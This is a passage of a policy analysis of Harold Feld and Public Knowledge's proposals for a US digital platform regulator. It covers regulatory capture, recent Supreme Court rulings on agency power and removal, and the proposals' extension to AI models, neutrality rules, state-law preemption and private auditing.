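A regulator that supervises a few large companies depends on them for information and often hires from them, so it may begin to see problems as they do, which is called regulatory capture. The 2020 plan is especially exposed to this risk because companies would help write the codes. To guard against it, Wheeler and colleagues relied on the agency's power to reject a code and act alone. But they also wanted commissioners with proven experience managing digital services, and many such people would come from the industry.

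Public Knowledge's main safeguard against capture is to leave other enforcers in place. It doesn't want federal law to override state law, and it would let other federal agencies keep their powers. If the commission became passive, a state attorney general could still sue. This limits the damage from capture but does little to prevent it.

The agency's funding could also affect its independence. In February 2026 Feld joined other specialists at a meeting in Washington on the design of a digital regulator. Lenhart and Ramzanali (2026) drew on the discussion in *A Research Agenda to Inform Policy Design for a New Digital Regulator*, which lists both capture and funding as open questions. One option is to charge companies fees, as the Food and Drug Administration does. Fees would reduce the agency's dependence on annual votes in Congress, but part of its budget would come from the companies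 it regulates.

Critics can also ask why Congress should create a new agency instead of relying on the FTC. Wheeler and colleagues answered that the FTC was overstretched, with duties ranging from funeral homes to robocalls. Under their plan, the FTC would keep its antitrust and deception cases, and the new agency would advise on mergers and fill the gaps in the FTC's authority.

Prem Trivedi of New America's Open Technology Institute, a policy research group, discussed the proposal at the paper's launch on April 28, 2025. He found parts of it compelling and had doubts about others, according to New America's *Building a Better Big Tech Mouse Trap* (2025). He said that even with a powerful new commission, Congress would still need to clarify and strengthen the FTC's authority over privacy and cybersecurity. That is hard to dispute, because hospitals, shops and data brokers also hold personal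 information but are not platforms.

Public Knowledge has not been consistent about this overlap. *Building a Better Big Tech Mouse Trap*, its announcement of the launch, promoted "one agency to act as the cop on the beat" as an alternative to relying on several. But its 2024 proposal would keep the others, so a platform could face the commission, the FTC and state governments over the same conduct. Keeping several enforcers is a safeguard against capture, but it duplicates their work. Congress could reduce the duplication by specifying which agency leads on each issue, while still allowing the others to act if the lead agency does not.

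### What courts will let an agency do

Recent Supreme Court decisions have made broad regulatory powers less secure. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency could decide questions of great economic or political importance. Courts still accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute until *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), which held that judges must decide for themselves what the statute means. Emerson (2025), in *The Existential Challenge to the Administrative State*, places *Loper Bright* in a series of rulings against federal agencies.

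In January 2025 a federal appeals court applied *Loper Bright* in Feld's own field, telecommunications. It struck down the FCC's net neutrality rules, which would have stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic. The judges disagreed with the FCC about how a 1996 law classified broadband, and they no longer had to defer to the agency.

Feld and Macpherson acknowledged that such rulings had made it harder for Congress to delegate authority. But the rulings support their preference for a new statute. Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, and a law written for platforms would need less interpretation than one written for telephones. Such a law could state that the commission may require data portability or stop a marketplace from favouring its own goods.

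But Feld also wants the commission to have broad powers to deal with problems no legislator has foreseen. A general instruction to protect the public interest would give it that flexibility, but courts now read that kind of language most sceptically. Congress could combine specific duties with a general power, and the specific duties would be more likely to survive a legal challenge.

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that defendants have a right to a jury trial when the government seeks civil penalties for securities fraud. The ruling could limit the commission's ability to impose penalties in its own proceedings. Its proposed power to sue in court would avoid much of this problem, but with some loss of the speed that Feld expects from a regulator.

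### A commission the president can dismiss

The independence Feld had emphasised in 2022 was already in doubt when the design paper appeared. In March 2025 President Trump had fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. According to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), the administration did not accuse Slaughter of misconduct and said only that her service did not fit its priorities.

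Feld described a wider loss of independence in testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee on October 29, 2025, saying that the heads of "theoretically independent agencies" were rushing to carry out the president's threats against critics (Feld 2025, *Testimony of Harold Feld*). His main evidence was the FCC. During Trump's first term, its chairman, Ajit Pai, took no action when the president demanded that NBC lose its licence. In the second term, Brendan Carr reopened complaints against three networks that his predecessor had dismissed. Carr also warned Disney, which owns ABC, that the FCC could deal with the talk-show host Jimmy Kimmel "the easy way or the hard way". ABC suspended Kimmel within hours and brought him back after a public outcry.

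Feld also criticised the FTC for investigating Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group that had reported on extremist content on Elon Musk's platform X. A federal judge blocked the FTC's demand for information because it was probably retaliatory. Feld recognised that the Supreme Court might soon end removal protection, and he asked Congress to supervise the agencies more closely, limit media mergers and promote competition between platforms. He did not ask for a new platform agency, but the hearing was about government pressure on speech, not platform regulation.

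On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter*, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the decision also lets the president dismiss the heads of many other independent agencies at will. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, warned that concentrating so much power in the president "invites real risks", as TechFreedom, a technology policy group, reported. Public Knowledge condemned the decision the same day in *Supreme Court Undermines Congress, FTC, and Independent Agencies, Threatening Consumers and Democracy* (2026). No separate response from Feld is known.

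The Communications Act of 1934 never gave the FCC, Feld's model, this protection. It sets fixed terms for commissioners but does not limit the president's reasons for removing them. In the FCC's *Gomez on SCOTUS Decision on Independent Federal Commissions* (2026), Commissioner Anna Gomez said Congress had deliberately insulated the agency from political pressure. Carr had told the Senate in December 2025 that it was not formally independent. Both had a point, because Congress gave the FCC several members from different parties, but its independence from the president depended largely on custom, and Pai and Carr behaved very differently under the same president and statute.

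This is a serious problem for Feld's 2022 argument. A platform commission could influence search rankings, recommendations and account removals, so a president who controlled it would have more power over public debate than one who controlled only broadcast licences. Mark Jamison, an economist at the University of Florida, draws the opposite lesson from the FCC's history. In *Disbanding the FCC*, he argues that the agency has become politicised as its original purpose has faded, and proposes distributing its essential work among other bodies. But moving the work would not by itself remove political control, since the president also directs executive agencies.

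*The Supreme Court's Decision in Trump v. Slaughter Is Misguided*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, is calmer, arguing that agencies can still do their jobs. They do keep their legal powers, and the Media Matters case shows that courts can stop some abuses. Feld's private right of action would also help, because a merchant could sue a platform even if the president had replaced every commissioner. It would do less for a platform under political pressure, which might prefer to comply quietly, as ABC briefly did.

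The ruling also weakens the case for a commission, which Feld and Macpherson had recommended. Its minority members are no longer secure, so it loses one of its main advantages over an executive agency, the alternative that the workshop considered in 2024 and that might act faster.

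## Applying the model to AI, 2023 to 2026

Public Knowledge began extending the platform proposal to AI in 2023, three years before the Supreme Court weakened independent commissions. Feld's own contributions are mainly remarks at an FCC workshop in July 2023, a post about state AI laws in September 2025, and a 2025 paper with Macpherson, in which they propose giving their commission power over generative AI. His colleagues wrote the more detailed plans for an AI regulator, which represent the organisation's position. Feld is not known to have testified to Congress about AI, although Public Knowledge's president, Chris Lewis, thanked him for contributing to a statement to senators.

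### Two warnings from the telephone network

The FCC and the National Science Foundation held the workshop on July 13, 2023, less than eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *What is the FCC's Role in Artificial Intelligence?*, Feld called the public reaction an "uncanny valley freakout", after the unease people feel when a machine seems almost human. He thought rules written in a panic over chatbots would be a poor fit for "insanely boring technical" AI, such as software that helps more users share the radio spectrum or keeps a network running efficiently. He wanted the FCC to encourage these tools but study them early, and he used two cases to explain why.

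The first concerns emergency calls. A 911 operator could send an ambulance to a landline's fixed address, but could locate a mobile phone only roughly, using measurements from nearby towers. By Feld's account, the FCC therefore required GPS in mobile phones around 2007. The people involved in the decision were thinking about ambulances, and nobody foresaw an industry of apps that would collect and sell users' locations. Feld thinks that including a consumer advocate in the discussions might have changed the outcome.

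Feld's account simplifies the history. The FCC set accuracy standards, which carriers could meet with GPS or with measurements from their own networks. A 1999 law required telephone companies to get a customer's express permission before disclosing the customer's location, except in emergencies, but it did not cover app developers, who came later. The full history supports Feld's wider argument better than his own version does, because Congress had recognised the privacy risk but regulated only one kind of company.

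The second case is the move to internet technology, which allowed telephone companies to divide the network into parts run by competing providers. This brought new services, but also "sunny day outages", which had no storm or other outside cause. They could affect millions of people in several states and sometimes took engineers days to trace. In April 2014, for example, a software error at a call-routing centre in Colorado left more than 11 million people in seven states without 911 service for up to six hours. No company was responsible for the whole network, and Feld says providers no longer understood how their own systems worked. He blames "reckless cheerleaders" who insisted that the FCC would frighten away innovation if it even studied the change. The agency assigned basic responsibilities only after things had gone wrong.

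Feld wanted the FCC to ask similar questions about AI, including who has to find and fix a fault when AI tools manage several connected networks, and whether a tool that improves traffic flow could also favour a company's business partners. He also wanted engineers to consider privacy while designing the tools, so that a network could deliver a message to the right place without revealing the user's location to anyone who didn't need it.

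Both cases are good arguments for giving an agency the staff and confidence to study a technology early, but weaker arguments for creating a new agency, because the FCC already had authority over phones and networks and, by Feld's account, failed to use it.

### Existing agencies and an expert regulator

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate committee for an agency that would license the most capable AI systems, according to Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*. Public Knowledge wrote to the senators the same day. Its *Submission for the Hearing Record* (2023), signed by competition policy director Charlotte Slaiman, proposed an expert AI authority inside the digital platform regulator and cited Feld's book.

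Four weeks later, Public Knowledge was less sure that the AI regulator and the platform regulator belonged together. In *Comments of Public Knowledge*, a filing with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, Garcia (2023) called the AI regulator a "distinct proposal" because its work would extend far beyond platforms, though he thought Congress might have good reasons to combine the two. In November, Lewis (2023) told senators that the platform agency should have authority over AI systems.

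Garcia's filing proposes two levels of oversight. Existing agencies would police AI in the fields they already know. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission was already updating its guidance on hiring software, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had confirmed that lenders must explain why they refused credit even when an algorithm made the decision. A new expert regulator would supply technical knowledge, coordinate the other agencies and fill gaps in their authority.

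Suppose landlords in several cities use screening software built on the same AI model, and the software rejects disabled applicants unusually often. The housing department can already act against the discrimination. But it may not be able to tell whether the fault lies in the model, the software company's changes, the data or the landlords' use of the product. The expert regulator could examine the model, even if its developer claimed trade secrets, and warn the agencies that oversee employers and lenders that use it. If a harmful use fell outside every agency's authority, the regulator could write a rule itself.

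The plan grew out of a 2018 Public Knowledge paper by Ryan Clough, who envisaged a body that would mainly advise and coordinate. It would strengthen other agencies, protect public values when the government bought AI, recruit specialists, find gaps in the law and help set international strategy. Garcia added the power to make and enforce rules for private developers. Lewis also wanted the agency to support audits and researchers' access to data, and to create safe harbours, which protect companies from liability in defined circumstances.

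Garcia wrote that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft would warmly welcome such a regulator. The evidence is good for OpenAI and Microsoft, but in the statement he quotes, Google asks only for sound government policies and does not mention an agency. The companies' support is a doubtful reason to favor a regulator, because an established developer can afford compliance more easily than a new competitor.

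### Is a chatbot a platform?

A chatbot does not fit Feld's definition of a platform, although Public Knowledge treats AI in its proposals as a natural addition to a platform regulator's work. A chatbot's users talk to a model rather than to each other. OpenAI lets users publish customised versions of ChatGPT for others, but most people can use the service without encountering one. A chatbot also lacks the strong network effects that the definition requires, because it is about as useful to one person whether a thousand or a billion others use it.

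Feld's test of dominance also gives unclear results. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, put ChatGPT's audience at more than 900 million users. That is about 15 per cent of the roughly six billion people online, far below the 50 per cent at which Feld would presume dominance. If the applicable population included only people who already use chatbots, the share could be well above half.

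A more basic problem is that the cost-of-exclusion formula exaggerates the harm of being left out of a service that has no network effects. Suppose a chatbot is worth 1 unit to each user, however many others use it, and 80 of 100 possible users have joined. The formula divides the total value of 80 by the 20 outsiders, giving a cost of exclusion of 4 each. But an outsider who joined would gain only 1, and one who could use a rival chatbot loses even less by being excluded.

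The platform model fits better when companies build their own products on someone else's AI model. Ramzanali and Rajan (2026), in *AI Neutrality*, treat large general-purpose models as platforms for other companies' applications. Their main example is Windsurf, which makes software that helps people write code. By April 2025 its annualised revenue had reached $100 million, and OpenAI was negotiating to buy it for about $3 billion. Soon after the press reported a deal, Anthropic, which had its own coding tool, gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would cut off direct access to some of its Claude models. Anthropic said it was reserving capacity for lasting partnerships, and its co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI.

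Windsurf was a customer buying an input for its product, so even this relationship only partly matches Feld's definition. But Feld is right to ask what a business loses when it is shut out. Windsurf lost some frustrated users to competitors, though it could still offer other companies' models. It also kept enough value that Google soon paid $2.4 billion for its leaders and technology, and another company bought the rest. The loss was serious, but smaller than the total loss a merchant might suffer if shut out of a platform with no substitute.

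Ramzanali and Rajan propose a neutrality rule derived from telephone law. A company that sells access to its model could not discriminate unreasonably between similar customers, or in favour of its own products, on access, price, speed or quality. It could still offer different tiers of service and refuse customers for reasons such as fraud or security. They conclude that the rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf, but this is less certain than they suggest. A company about to join Anthropic's main competitor may not be similar to Anthropic's other customers, and a real shortage of computing capacity could be a reasonable ground for refusal.

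Unlike most of Feld's competition rules, the neutrality rule would not require a finding of dominance. It could therefore apply to model developers even though none clearly passes his 50 per cent threshold. Ramzanali and Rajan cite an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that in 2025 Anthropic received 40 per cent of spending on access to models, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent.

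Goldstein and Salib think that such markets need little intervention. The usual argument for AI monopoly is that more users provide more training data, which improves the model and attracts still more users. Goldstein and Salib reply that developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning. A model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. Developers therefore need good problems and simulated environments more than users' conversations.

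Rivals can also catch up cheaply. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a better model for just over $5 million, excluding the cost of its earlier research. Goldstein and Salib particularly oppose utility-style regulation, in which the government controls price and quality, because even experts cannot predict which technical approach will succeed. They add that the prospect of some temporary market power encourages companies to innovate.

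These arguments weaken Feld's dominance test more than they do the neutrality rule. If network effects matter little, there is no reason to expect a leading model to stay ahead once it passes 50 per cent. OpenAI's share of spending fell from half to 27 per cent in about two years. But Goldstein and Salib set aside vertical integration, in which one company operates at several levels of an industry, and Windsurf's trouble came from a supplier that was also a competitor. A neutrality rule would also leave companies free to set prices and improve their models. Ramzanali and Rajan add that even a short-lived leader can do lasting damage to the businesses that depend on it.

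*The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that the European Union's Digital Markets Act could soon become outdated because its drafters did not have AI specifically in mind. A US platform law extended to AI could face the same problem. Congress could reduce that risk by writing separate duties for model developers, even if the same agency enforced them.

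### Dangers before release

Feld's tools protect people who use a platform or want to use it. A powerful AI model can be dangerous before it has any users, for example if someone steals it or if it is capable of helping people build a weapon. An unreleased model has no users, so its cost of exclusion is zero however dangerous it is. Data portability would not reduce the danger, and an unrestricted right of access could increase it.

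Feld has written little about this kind of danger. In 2023 he dismissed billionaires who warned that AI would kill everyone. But his complaint about the telephone outages, that the FCC waited for failures before it acted, also supports examining a model before release. Garcia went further and suggested independent audits before deployment.

Communications law has a closer precedent than common carriage for approving AI models before release. Manufacturers must show that phones and wireless routers meet the FCC's limits on radio emissions before selling them. Radio tests measure emissions against a fixed limit, but Garcia expected methods of testing AI to go out of date quickly. An agency that approved models would need authority to revise its tests often and to delay a release when the results were unclear. Neither Feld nor Garcia explains what evidence would justify a delay.

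### Can the FCC override state AI laws?

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the FCC to examine whether state AI rules interfered with the agency's work. Carr then suggested that the FCC could act against state laws that blocked "modern infrastructure". Shortly before the FCC's September meeting, Feld replied in Public Knowledge's *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* that the agency had no such power.

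Feld begins with three ways federal law can displace state law. Congress can displace it expressly, but has not done so for AI. Congress can also regulate a field so completely that it leaves the states no room, but the Communications Act preserves a role for them. Finally, Congress can authorise an agency to make rules that override conflicting state laws, but only on subjects the agency has authority to regulate, and Feld finds no such authority over AI.

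Carr cited Section 253 of the act, which bars state laws that prevent companies from offering a "telecommunications service", such as ordinary telephone service. AI generates and processes information, so it is at most an "information service", over which the FCC has much less power. The agency also has "ancillary" authority over matters closely tied to those Congress assigned it, but courts have kept this narrow. One appeals court refused to let the FCC require copy protection in television equipment, because the rule governed what happened after the equipment received the broadcast. Feld thinks AI falls outside the FCC's authority for similar reasons.

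Feld points out that the FCC weakened its own position by deregulating. Under Pai, the agency adopted an order in December 2017 that gave up most of its authority over broadband and tried to stop states from regulating broadband themselves. In 2019 a federal appeals court struck down the ban on state rules because the FCC could not use authority it no longer claimed to have.

Feld also suggests, less convincingly, that AI may not even be an information service, though his main argument does not depend on this. He reasons that the act says such services travel "via telecommunications", and the law no longer treats broadband as a telecommunications service. But broadband still carries data, whatever its legal category, and Feld recognises that his reading would exclude every internet application.

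The administration tried again in December 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order telling the FCC to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The order cannot give the FCC authority that Congress withheld, so Feld's objection applies to it as well. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, has contested every federal attempt at preemption since that month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

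Congress itself could still override the states. In June 2026 it was negotiating with the White House over a deal to preempt some state AI laws in return for support for child online safety legislation, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026). There was no bill text yet. A coalition of states had just subpoenaed OpenAI, the kind of enforcement a deal might restrict. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that a Utah lawmaker, a technology industry representative and a privacy advocate were still divided over preemption in December. Feld's legal argument would not stop Congress, but Public Knowledge opposes preemption even by the regulator it wants to create.

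### A public agency or private auditors

The Center for Data Innovation and the R Street Institute, think tanks that generally favour light regulation, object that no single agency can regulate every use of AI. A medical device, a hiring tool and a self-driving car need different expertise, and other agencies already oversee all three. Public Knowledge accepts much of this. Its *Digital Regulator Proposal Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) says that no single agency could monitor even the digital platforms, and argues for keeping the other agencies for that reason. The two sides disagree about whether those agencies also need an expert regulator above or beside them. The housing example suggests that they need shared technical help, but an advisory body without the power to make rules could provide much of it.

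Support for a full agency now extends well beyond Public Knowledge. The Institute for Data, Democracy, and Politics' *Designing a New Digital Regulator* (2026) lists more than 20 works that propose or analyse a federal regulator for AI and technology. Sunstein's *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026) calls for a commission, probably with five members, whose first task would be to report on AI's dangers within 90 days. Sunstein, a legal scholar who once ran the White House's regulatory review office, doubts that Congress can still make the commission independent. He suggests that a president might publicly promise not to dismiss its members without cause, though no court could enforce the promise.

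Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues against a regulator controlled by the White House. He says AI companies already have internal safety systems, so they need independent standard-setting and auditing. In July 2026 the administration was considering a similar approach, an independent body that would vet AI models with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The body would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private overseer of stockbrokers that Wheeler and colleagues had cited in 2020.

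In 2023, Garcia had answered the case for private auditing. He thought that an audit does little good if a company can ignore the result, and that companies that write the criteria can choose ones they will meet. He wanted the government to help write the tests and to back them with enforceable rules.

Private auditors and a public regulator can work together, as they do in the FCC's checks on radio equipment. Private laboratories test many of the devices and private bodies certify them, but the FCC sets the limits and can act against products that break them. An AI regulator could use auditors in the same way to bring in expertise that the government struggles to hire, but this would not remove the problem of presidential control. Even the private body that regulates stockbrokers answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose members the president can now dismiss. A private AI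 auditor with no public supervisor would be less exposed to presidential control, but it would have difficulty stopping a company that rejected its findings.
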